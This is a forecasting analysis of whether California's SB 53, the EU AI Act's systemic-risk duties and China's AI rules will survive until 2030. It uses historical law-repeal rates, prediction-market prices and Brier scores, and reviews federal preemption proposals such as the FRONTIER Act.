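The EU rarely repeals a major law outright, but it can postpone one quickly. A 2022 directive required large companies to publish detailed information about their environmental and social impact. On 26 February 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying and reducing these duties. By 14 April, less than seven weeks later, the Parliament and the Council had adopted a two-year delay for companies that had not yet started reporting. Negotiators did not agree on the reductions until December 2025, when they limited the duties to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. This exempted most of the roughly 50,000 companies originally covered.

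Lawmakers would probably not have time to rewrite the systemic-risk duties in the few months between the AI Act's August 2029 review and the test date, but they would have time to postpone them.

The cuts to the sustainability rules also left the largest companies covered, because lawmakers had set out to relieve smaller ones. A similar cut to the AI Act might free many providers but still bind the top developers, in which case the duties would pass the substance test.

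Both changes came through an "omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended the AI Act the same way. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal scholarship site, published a warning that routine use of omnibuses could let the EU make changes through procedural shortcuts faster than it could through normal lawmaking. If that is right, loss rates from before 2025 are too low to use as estimates for the years ahead.

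Courts are a slower threat. A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls and online connections for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down eight years later, in April 2014, because it interfered too much with privacy and data protection. The case shows that the court will annul a major law, but it is a poor guide to how likely the court is to annul the systemic-risk duties, because the ruling rested on the mass collection of personal data, which those duties do not require.

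Together with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, these laws had a combined life of about 21 years by the end of 2025. One was lost completely and another lost most of its coverage, so each kind of loss occurred about 5% of the time per year. Both rates are probably too high for a typical EU law, since the two laws that failed were included because of their failure.

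### How long before the first fine

Laws that survive may still take years to produce a penalty. The table covers four that regulate large technology companies, among others.

| Law | Duties began | First large or public penalty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | May 2018 | France fines Google €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months |
| Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | Commission fines Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, April 2025 | 13 months |
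| Digital Services Act | August 2023, for the largest platforms | Commission fines X €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months |
| California privacy law | January 2020 | Sephora agrees to pay $1.2 million, August 2022 | 32 months |

The Digital Services Act is probably the best guide to the AI Act, because the Commission enforces both against a small number of very large companies. If the first AI Act fine takes as long as the first Digital Services Act fine did, it would come in November 2028, counting from August 2026, when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began. The same comparison with the privacy law gives a date of about September 2028 for SB 53. Both dates fall inside the two-year window for judging enforcement on 1 January 2030, though only by about a year.

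California's figure is a less reliable guide to SB 53. The state's privacy law covers thousands of businesses, which gives the attorney general many potential targets, while SB 53's penalties apply to only a handful of developers, who may all comply. Lawsuits can also leave a law unenforced. In the Colorado and net neutrality cases, the state stopped enforcing its law before any court had ruled against it.

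### China's interim rules

Chinese ministries often label rules "interim" or "trial", but such rules can stay in force for years. The 2016 Interim Measures on ride-hailing are a good comparison for those on generative AI because seven government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, jointly issued the ride-hailing rules to control a new industry. Ministries amended them in 2019 and 2022, and they were still in force after nine years.

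Other interim rules gave way to new versions:

- Rules on news websites from November 2000 lasted until September 2005, when broader regulations on internet news succeeded them.
- Rules on internet publishing took effect in August 2002, and the government replaced them in March 2016.
- Rules on internet culture, covering products such as online music and games, dated from July 2003. Their replacement in April 2011 was still called "interim".
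- Competition rules on monopoly agreements took effect in September 2019. The regulator dropped "interim" from the title when it replaced them in April 2023.

In each case except peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match borrowers with individual lenders, companies still had to deal with a regulator over the same activity. Four agencies issued interim rules for peer-to-peer lending in August 2016. After a wave of frauds and failures, the authorities closed down the industry, and by November 2020 no platforms were left for the rules to cover.

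These six cases cover about 43 years combined, during which four rules were replaced and one lost the whole industry it regulated. The original text was replaced at a rate of about 9% a year, while regulation of the activity ended at a rate of about 2% a year. A Chinese rule is much more likely to be rewritten than abandoned. The 2022 algorithm provisions and the 2025 labeling measures do not have "interim" in their titles, which is some reason to expect their texts to last longer.

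### Starting loss rates

These case-based rates come from a few rules chosen by hand. Laws that a court struck down or a legislature gutted are easier to remember than laws that have worked quietly for 15 years, so the list probably contains too many failures. But AI rules are prominent and rich companies oppose some of them, so they resemble the famous cases more than the average statute. The first point is a reason to lower the estimated failure rate for AI rules and the second is a reason to raise it, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

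The 0.7% ceiling for major repeals from the studies of Congress is too low for SB 53. Repealing a federal law usually requires both chambers and the president, but a state law can be repealed by its own legislature, preempted by Congress or struck down by the courts. The ceiling is still a useful check on forecasts that treat repeal as routine.

In both the American and European cases, lawmakers have found it easiest to stop duties that had not yet taken effect. Colorado's act and California's spam ban were stopped before their start dates, and the EU's delays on sustainability reporting and high-risk AI went to companies whose duties had not yet begun. The main duties in all three AI regimes already apply, which justifies a rate for SB 53 below the 12% to 16% found by counting from the date a law was signed.

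The ranges below are judgments based on this evidence, not published estimates. They cover only whether a rule is in force. The last column applies each rate for three years.

| Type of rule | Yearly loss rate | Chance of lasting until January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US state technology law already in operation | 4–12% | 68–88% |
| EU duties that already apply | 1–4% | 88–97% |
| Chinese "interim" rule, original text | 6–14% | 64–83% |
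| Other Chinese ministry rule, original text | 3–8% | 78–91% |
| Chinese rule, original or replacement | 1–3% | 91–97% |

The state range starts well below the 9% observed for laws in operation because that figure rests on a single loss, AB 587. It extends slightly above 9% because SB 53 faces an unusually active federal campaign against state AI laws. The sample includes the data retention directive only because it was struck down, so the EU range is lower than the sample's 5%. To allow for the EU narrowing its duties until they no longer cover most leading developers, a forecaster could add 1 to 3 percentage points a year. That is less than the sustainability case alone suggests, because those cuts left the biggest companies covered.

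## What prediction markets and forecasting tournaments have said, and how they scored

Prediction markets let people trade on whether an event will happen. If a share that pays $1 when the event happens sells for 30 cents, the market's implied probability is about 30%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open instead ask people for probabilities and combine the answers.

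There appears to be no public forecasting question on whether any of the three regimes will be in force on 1 January 2030. The available forecasts cover related events, such as a court order against SB 53 or a federal law that overrides state law, and many have very few participants. They are still a useful check on base rates drawn from older laws.

### A court order against SB 53

The most worrying forecast comes from Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025). In February 2026 its forecasters gave a 72.4% chance that a court would stop California from enforcing "any part" of SB 53 before that date, up 13 points in a month. The site opened the question on 26 December 2025, two weeks after President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws.

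A 72.4% chance over about eight months is equivalent to roughly 85% a year, far above the 4–12% yearly loss rate suggested by older state laws. But the two figures measure different things, because the 72.4% covered events that could have left SB 53's main duties in place, including a temporary restraining order, a declaration that one minor provision was illegal, or a settlement that stopped enforcement.

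Partial defeats of this kind are also common. Lawsuits prevented full enforcement of three of the five state laws in the previous section (Colorado's AI Act, California's net neutrality law and AB 587). It would be reasonable to give a high probability to some court setback over several years, but expecting one within eight months was much bolder.

The February price also predates a relevant ruling. On 5 March 2026 a judge refused x.AI's request to block a different California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win (*X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Manifold's *Will California's AI training data transparency law go into effect in 2026* had a price of 52%, but only one person had traded on it.

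Good Judgment Open's *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal* (2025) is the equivalent question about New York's RAISE Act, another safety law for the largest AI developers. The only available figure for New York is 50% on the day the question opened, so comparing the two forecasts is little help in judging whether people thought California's law was unusually vulnerable.

### A federal law that overrides the states

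Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* stood at 38% in November 2025, with six traders, and had fallen to 24% by March 2026, with 13 traders. Most of the fall could have come from Congress having less time left. If traders had kept the same view of the chance of passage each month, the price would still have dropped to about 29%.

The question's creator would resolve it yes even if Congress overrode only some kinds of state AI rules or penalized states for having them. A law that displaced state rules on chatbots for children, for example, would count even if it did not affect SB 53. But the question excludes "implicit" preemption, where a federal law displaces conflicting state rules without saying so. Congress could therefore weaken SB 53 and the market could still resolve no.

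A second market more closely matches the threat SB 53 faces. In December 2025, after five people had traded, Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* put the chance of such a moratorium being in place at some point before 2030 at 34%. To count, the moratorium must cover most forms of state AI regulation, including rules on catastrophic risk.

That price implies a 66% chance of no moratorium over about four years. The fourth root of 0.66 is 0.901, so the yearly chance of a moratorium is about 10%. If none is in place in December 2026, the same rate gives a 27% chance of one over the remaining three years.

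By the same calculation, the 38% price for any kind of preemption implies a probability of about 35% a year. The two prices were recorded within about a month of each other, so the gap between 35% and 10% is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to news. Traders thought some federal override was far more likely than a sweeping one.

The moratorium market's 10% is only a rough estimate of SB 53's risk of preemption. The market also counts a law that makes more than $10 billion in federal funding depend on states giving up their AI rules, but California could refuse the money and keep SB 53. It would also count a moratorium that began in 2027 and expired in 2028, although SB 53 might be enforceable again by the test date. A narrow law that overrode only state rules for frontier models would end SB 53, but the market would still resolve no.

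One market names SB 53, and it has the best criteria of the group. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028* resolves yes only if a federal statute already in effect regulates AI safety, transparency or incident reporting and displaces major provisions of the California act. Executive orders, court decisions and funding conditions do not count. If California repeals or materially changes SB 53 first, the market resolves no.

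The market's price is worthless as a forecast. In April 2026 it stood at 50%, with only one trader. That trader had bet on no because the description gave the wrong deadline, then sold when the creator admitted the mistake. Taken literally, 50% would mean a yearly risk of nearly 25%.

Traders have paid more attention when a vote was near. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025* covered the ten-year moratorium then before Congress. It resolved no after drawing 61 traders and 120,000 mana in trading, more than 200 times the volume of the moratorium market that runs to 2030.

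### New federal safety rules

Several market questions cover whether the federal government will regulate AI. A federal safety law could replace SB 53's duties or include a clause overriding state laws, but it could also leave state laws in place, so none of these prices is a direct estimate of the risk to SB 53.

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had the most forecasters, 820. According to the full wording in Manifold's copy of the question, the statute or order must place a new requirement on private companies, such as risk assessments or incident reporting, that depends on a model's general capability. A federal version of SB 53 would qualify, but so would an executive order with such a requirement, which could not override a California statute.

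Polymarket's criteria suit this purpose less well. According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*, a page that tracks the market, a bill counts only if it bans certain AI systems, restricts training or uses, or requires human oversight. The market would probably resolve no if Congress copied SB 53's reporting duties into federal law and overrode the original, but it would resolve yes if Congress only banned chatbots from some kinds of customer service.

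Kalshi's rules are similar and also count certain export restrictions, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026*, a listing in a cryptocurrency wallet. The closest match to SB 53's focus on large models is one answer in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law before January*, on restrictions for models above a certain size or amount of compute. Traders in that market gave a law on deepfakes of real people a 43% chance, more than three times the chance they gave the restrictions on large models.

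| Federal action | Price | Date of price | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based safety requirement, by law or executive order, in 2026 | 21% | July 2026 | 820 forecasters |
| Same question, play money | 26% | May 2026 | 34 traders |
| AI safety bill before 2027 (Polymarket) | 30% | 18 May 2026 | $98,200 traded |
| Same question, 12 days later | 13% | 30 May 2026 | About $99,000 traded |
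| Law regulating AI by 1 January 2027 (Kalshi) | 32% | March 2026 | Not given |
| Restrictions on models above a size or compute level by 3 January 2027 | 13% | October 2025 | 21 traders |
| Government veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028 | 10% | November 2025 | 72 forecasters |
| Mandatory safety checks, by law, regulation or order, before 20 January 2029 | 35% | 2025 | Not given |

The veto figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), and the last row comes from the related questions listed in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). The same list gave a 72% chance that, before 2028, a new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed-source AI. That is hard to reconcile with a 35% chance of safety checks of any kind over a longer period. Both forecasts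 could be right if Congress restricted open models without requiring checks, but a gap this large suggests that different people answered the questions or that they read them differently.

### The State of AI Report's prediction

Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey by a venture capital firm, makes predictions and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted, without giving a probability, that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional.

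The first half of the prediction nearly came true within two months. The order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but did not ban them. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America* explained in mid-2026 that the prediction would count as fully correct only if the Supreme Court ruled against the order or its main applications. The Court had not done so by 8 October, when the 2026 edition appeared, and the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction "Partial".

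In April 2026, Manifold's *SOAI#10* market, with 34 traders, had given an 82% chance that the team would grade the prediction as fulfilled. The market's title, "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order", left out the prediction's reference to the Supreme Court. One trader argued that the order was unconstitutional in practice and that the team would probably see it that way. The traders' mistake was about how the team would grade the prediction's wording, and had little to do with politics.

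If this prediction had fully come true, the Supreme Court would have ruled against the order, which would have helped state laws such as SB 53. The prediction is easy to misread as a warning about SB 53.

Of the team's 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses, a hit rate of 48% if partials don't count as hits. Only seven were labeled "policy", with three hits, three partials and one miss. One of those partials was a 2024 prediction that the EU would implement the AI Act more softly than expected. None of the team's nine predictions for 2027 concerns SB 53, the EU's systemic-risk duties or China's rules.

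### EU enforcement and designation

Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* stood at 63% in May 2026, with 11 traders. It resolves yes if the AI Office or a national authority publicly announces a formal enforcement action in 2026 against a provider of a model with systemic risk. A fine or an order to withdraw a model would count, but so would a formal request for information. Because the Commission's powers began only in August, the traders were in effect forecasting the last five months of the year.

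The AI Office made formal requests on 24 August, so the question will probably resolve yes. It could still resolve no if the office's public statements don't count as an announcement or don't identify a provider with a systemic-risk model.

If a 63% chance of at least one request in five months reflected a constant rate, the chance of at least one in 2028 or 2029 would be about 99%. That is too high, because the office might send a batch of requests when its powers are new and then send few or none. Still, if the duties remain in force, the EU should easily pass a test that counts information requests. The price doesn't measure the chance of fines or recalls.

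Metaculus has asked about an earlier step, whether the European Commission would designate at least one general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk by the end of 2025. In November 2025, 85 forecasters put the chance at 35% (Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025)). The question was open for only a day, and its crowd forecast included bots. The duties could still apply if the answer was no, because models above the compute threshold need no designation.

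Another question, *Will the European Commission's AI Office publish a revised draft* on Metaculus, was about the voluntary Code of Practice. It drew 114 forecasters and resolved no. Neither answer would have been much evidence of whether the duties themselves will last.

### China

No market or tournament appears to have asked whether China's filing or labeling rules will survive, or whether the authorities will enforce them.

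The closest forecasting question is *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American research organization. It concerned whether new binding national measures on AI would take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. RAND later suspended the question, and there is no published crowd forecast.

China's labeling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, so on a plain reading the answer was yes. But that doesn't show what happened to the older rules, because the answer would be the same whether Beijing had added to the filing system or replaced it. For China, forecasters therefore have only the history of older Chinese rules and evidence of how the authorities behave.

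### Scores

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Four related questions have both a known outcome and a published probability:

| Question | Final or latest price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law substantively regulating AI before 2026 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
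| Moratorium of five years or more in the 2025 budget law | 0.1% | No | Below 0.0001 |
| Publication of the EU AI Act before 25 May 2024 | 16% | No | 0.026 |
| Rules for foundation models in the EU AI Act | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |

The first row comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, and the second from the Metaculus question on the budget law. The third comes from a question on Good Judgment Open (2023) that 40 people answered. The fourth comes from *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), which had 92 forecasters.

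The average score of 0.006 is excellent but nearly meaningless because these are late prices, and the answer is often obvious by the end of a question. RAND's 1% was the last crowd forecast before closing, when Congress had almost no time left to act. A fair test would use prices from months before each deadline. The 16% was unusually high for a final forecast and should have been closer to zero. Perhaps some forecasters had stopped updating their forecasts.

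Other questions have resolved, but there is no price to score for them. They include Manifold's market on the 2025 moratorium, the Metaculus question on the Code, and Polymarket's market on an AI safety bill in 2025. The Polymarket market resolved no after $128,900 of trading, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025*.

The more informative forecasts are still open or have no confirmed result. Their possible scores are:

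| Question | Price | Score if no | Score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court blocks part of SB 53 before 10 October 2026 | 72.4% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| State of AI Report grades its prediction as fulfilled | 82% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Federal preemption law by 3 January 2027 (March 2026 price) | 24% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Federal safety requirement in 2026 (July 2026 price) | 21% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| EU enforcement action in 2026 | 63% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
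| EU designates a model by the end of 2025 | 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The SB 53 question reached its deadline in October, but whether any court granted qualifying relief is unconfirmed. If none did, the 72% forecast scored more than twice as badly as a constant 50% forecast would have. That one miss would be weak evidence against the forecasters, because an event with a 72% chance fails to happen 28% of the time.

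The "Partial" grade also leaves the second row's score unsettled, because the market's creator promised to resolve it yes or no. No seems the better reading, and it would give the row the worst score in the table.

### How much weight the prices deserve

Some of these numbers can move on very little money. Polymarket's price for a federal AI safety bill fell from 30% on 18 May 2026 to 13% on 30 May. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) gives the later figure. Cumulative trading in the market rose from $98,200 to about $99,000 in those 12 days, so the price fell 17 points on roughly $1,000 of trading. Orrery's *The market moved* describes a one-day fall of seven points in the same market and gives the volume as $151.51.

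Some participants are also not independent of each other. In May an automated account on Manifold switched from no to yes on the federal safety question after an AI model with web search put the chance at 45%. If several accounts consult similar models, the market price may be closer to one opinion than to the combined view of many traders.

All the US prices predate the November 2026 elections, and the newest is from July. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could make a bare moratorium less likely and a federal safety law more likely. Such a law might also override state laws, so the total risk to SB 53 could have risen or fallen. The moratorium market's 34% is a year old and is weak evidence without a new assessment of Congress.

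People also tend to write questions about whatever is in the news. There are many about Congress but none about whether California will repeal SB 53, whether the state's attorney general will ever enforce it, or whether the EU will postpone its duties. The lack of a market doesn't make those risks zero, so they need to be estimated from other evidence.

The prices can still shift an estimate slightly. Suppose a forecaster starts with a yearly loss rate of 8% for SB 53, the middle of the range for state technology laws, which gives a 22% chance of losing the law within three years. The moratorium market implies a 27% chance of losing it to a moratorium alone. If repeal and court defeat together add 4% a year, the total rises to about 35%. Giving this market-based figure a fifth of the weight, which is generous for a market with five traders, would raise the forecaster's estimate from 22% to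 about 25%. The 8%, the 4% and the weights are illustrative, but with any reasonable weights a market this thin should shift the estimate by only a few points.

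## Whether Congress or the courts will override SB 53

Congress can override a state law with one sentence in a federal statute. A court can block the law if it conflicts with the US Constitution or an existing federal statute. The president can do neither alone, but he can sign or veto bills and order the Justice Department to sue.

The federal proposals differ most in what would replace SB 53. Some would freeze state laws and add few or no federal duties. Others would move most of SB 53's duties into federal law, or set a federal minimum and let California require more.

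### Two failed attempts to freeze state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The bill was going through reconciliation, a Senate procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little connection to the budget. To fit that rule, Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed to shorten the ban to five years, but Blackburn backed out on 30 June. The next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

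That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the freeze voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. But they lost in a Republican Senate, on a bill that needed only a simple majority. Outside reconciliation, a similar freeze would need 60 votes to end debate.

Later that year Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress almost always passes it. Republicans gave up in December. The news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Senate Majority Leader John Thune calling the measure "controversial" and saying both sides were "kind of dug in". Neither attempt offered opponents much in exchange for the state laws they would lose.

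### The Great American AI Act draft

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, traces the change in the bargain to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He notes that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave Mythos as her reason for joining Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long wanted to preempt state AI laws.

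In June they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft for comment, but had not yet introduced it as a bill. The draft covers schools, jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier models, but the Future of Privacy Forum judges in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the frontier-model rules matter most to many developers.

The preemption clause in Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would exempt laws of general application and rules on what happens after a developer deploys a model. The clause would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

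In return, federal law would require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The $500 million revenue threshold and the reporting deadlines match SB 53's, and Bullock finds that some of the wording comes almost verbatim from California's law. The draft is tougher than SB 53 in allowing fines of up to $1 million a day and in requiring large developers to get audits from organizations that the Commerce Department licenses, though the audit section would also expire after three years.

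Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the clause could preempt all three.

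The draft defines "development" to include evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds, which is much of what an SB 53 framework describes. California could argue that the draft doesn't override its incident-reporting requirements, because many incidents happen after deployment. It could make a similar argument for its whistleblower protections, which regulate how employers treat their staff. Even if both arguments succeeded, the draft would still override SB 53's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports.

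Bullock's main objection is that the draft would preempt many other state laws along with SB 53. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so courts would have to look for the nearest comparison. The CAN-SPAM Act displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge need only read the state law's text. Bullock thinks the draft's wording would instead lead judges to ask what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the draft could preempt a chatbot law if developers could comply only by retraining the model.

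This disagreement barely affects whether the draft would override SB 53, but it could determine whether Congress passes the draft. Under the broad reading, child-safety groups have a reason to oppose it. Bullock believes that if the sponsors limited preemption to the three frontier laws, most AI safety groups and several other opponents would support the draft or become neutral.

Because the freeze would last three years, the forecast also depends on when Congress might enact the draft. If Congress enacted it before 1 January 2027, the freeze would end before the test date of 1 January 2030, and SB 53 would probably become enforceable again because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. If Congress enacted it in 2027 or later, the freeze would still block SB 53 on the test date.

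### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's press release, reproduced by Capitol Releases, says they spent seven weeks reworking it, partly to narrow the preemption.

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate companies that only use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The clause would never expire, unlike the one in the June draft.

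The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), also from Trahan's office, names SB 53 as a target, along with the New York and Illinois laws. But the word "new" is ambiguous. It could refer to duties that states create after the federal act passes, which would spare SB 53, or to any duty beyond the federal ones. The summary and the ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, suggest that Congress meant to cover existing laws. California would probably lose an argument that SB 53 is exempt, but that depends on the act's final wording.

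The federal duties would easily count as a replacement. Large developers would have to publish frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements, undergo a yearly compliance audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power California lacks.

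The bill keeps SB 53's computing threshold but changes the financial one. It defines a "large" developer as one that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup with low revenue and enormous computing bills would face heavier duties than under SB 53, and a company with $600 million in revenue and a modest AI budget would face lighter ones. The leading developers would count as large under either test. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by rule, so a later administration could reduce the number of developers covered without returning to Congress.

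Whistleblowers would lose out in a different way under each bill:

| SB 53 duty | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Replaced | Replaced, with federal minimum requirements |
| Transparency reports | Replaced | Replaced |
| Incident reports | Replaced; California's version might partly survive | Replaced |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Probably lost, though federal frameworks cover internal use | Replaced by federal reports |
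| Whistleblower protections | Unclear; the federal version covers only violations of federal law | Probably survive; no federal version |

The June draft would protect any employee or contractor at an AI company, a wider group than SB 53 does. But it would not protect someone who reported a serious danger that broke no federal law, which Bullock considers a major defect. The July bill has no whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the omission, as does the online analysis *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The damage in California may be smaller than these critics suggest, because whistleblower protection is not among the three subjects that Section 9 takes away from the states.

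Both bills would also let state attorneys general who opted in enforce the federal duties. But under the audit sections, a federal suit would block or pause a state's suit over the same violations. An administration that preferred lenient enforcement could therefore slow California's enforcement by suing first.

### The Senate talks and the November revision

A third proposal came from the Senate, where Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes the terms reported by Reuters. The bill would override state AI laws. It would also give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision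 in court.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that a bill under discussion might let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators had published no text, so nobody could compare the bill's duties with SB 53's one by one. A duty of care backed by a power to block releases could constrain developers more than SB 53 does, but it would still fail the replacement test if developers had to show their proof only to the regulator, in private.

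The talks soon ran into disputes over how far to go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, though Gold still called the bill the one most likely to lead to action that year. By 29 September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

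On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The most important question is whether that text keeps the July clause or sets a federal floor, meaning minimum duties that states may exceed. A floor would leave all of SB 53 in force, although California could accept federal incident reports in place of those SB 53 requires.

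### What the current Congress can still do

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the House bill as pending in committee, with three sponsors from each party.

A stand-alone bill has almost no chance of passing in the time left. Congress could more realistically add a clause to a defense or spending bill, but that method failed a year ago. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats and would need Democratic votes to reach 60. Most Democrats have little reason to provide those votes in December when they can write their own bill in January. A reasonable estimate is a 1% chance that this Congress overrides SB 53 or sets federal frontier-safety duties.

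### A Democratic Congress and President Trump

From January 2027, each side can block the bill the other most wants. Democratic leaders can refuse to hold a vote on a bill that only freezes state laws, and Trump can veto one that regulates developers but leaves state laws in place. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

Analysts of the election mostly agree on this arithmetic but draw different conclusions from it. Transformer, an AI policy publication, argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Pro-safety campaign groups did well and the industry's groups did badly. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hearings could build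 support for a bill, but Congress could also hold them instead of passing one.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to have more influence. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he says that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation but that any bill must survive a president who prefers a light touch. He sees this as an opening for modest rules. He and Transformer disagree about who would have to compromise. If Londono is right, a federal law might look much like SB 53, which is also fairly modest.

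*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, supports that possibility. It finds that the most ambitious state bills have failed, while those that mirror what companies already do have passed. It suggests that the bills that passed could be a blueprint for a federal law that preempts the states. Bullock also wants a federal law but sees the state laws as a foundation for stronger ones. He worries that a preemptive law based on what was politically possible in 2026 could lock in weak rules while models become more dangerous.

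Under both arguments, the easiest deal seems to be replacing SB 53 with a federal law that gives Democrats binding duties and Trump one national rule. The FRONTIER Act already combines the two, and one of its Democratic sponsors, Scott Peters, is from California, whose representatives helped stop a preemptive privacy bill in 2022.

There are also good reasons to expect no deal. The House bill's sponsors were fairly junior and had no evident support from their party leaders, and Bullock expected opposition from both parties. The Democratic House AI Commission said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state. With larger majorities, Democrats may prefer to wait for a president who would sign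 a federal floor.

A serious AI incident could end the deadlock in Congress, but the effect on SB 53 would depend on which bill was ready. Congress might rush through a framework that already preempted state law, or it might find it politically impossible to remove state safeguards after an accident. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing in September to regulate AI, but warned that legislation might not come quickly.

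Together, these considerations suggest about a 25% chance that Congress enacts a frontier-safety law or a broad override of state laws in 2027 or 2028. This is well above the success rate of recent preemption bills, all of which have failed, because AI has become a much bigger political issue and there is now a workable draft compromise.

### A new president in 2029

Trump cannot run again, so a new president will take office on 20 January 2029, about two and a half weeks after a new Congress. The new president and Congress will have less than a year before the test date. Congress can pass a president's top priority in that time, as it did with the tax cuts of December 2017. But the Affordable Care Act took until March of Obama's second year, despite large Democratic majorities.

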